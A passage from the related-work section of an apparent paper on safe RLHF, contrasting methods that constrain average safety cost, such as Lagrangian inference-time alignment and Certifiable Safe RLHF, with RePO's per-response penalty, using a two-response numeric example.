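Other researchers still constrain the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and use a small set of examples to estimate a single multiplier, which they use in scoring candidate responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for constraining the average because a constraint on every response would require controlling the worst case over all possible responses, which makes optimization brittle. It penalizes max(average cost, 0) with a fixed weight. This penalty is zero for the two responses with costs of −10 and 5, whereas RePO takes the maximum before averaging and so penalizes an average violation of 2.5.
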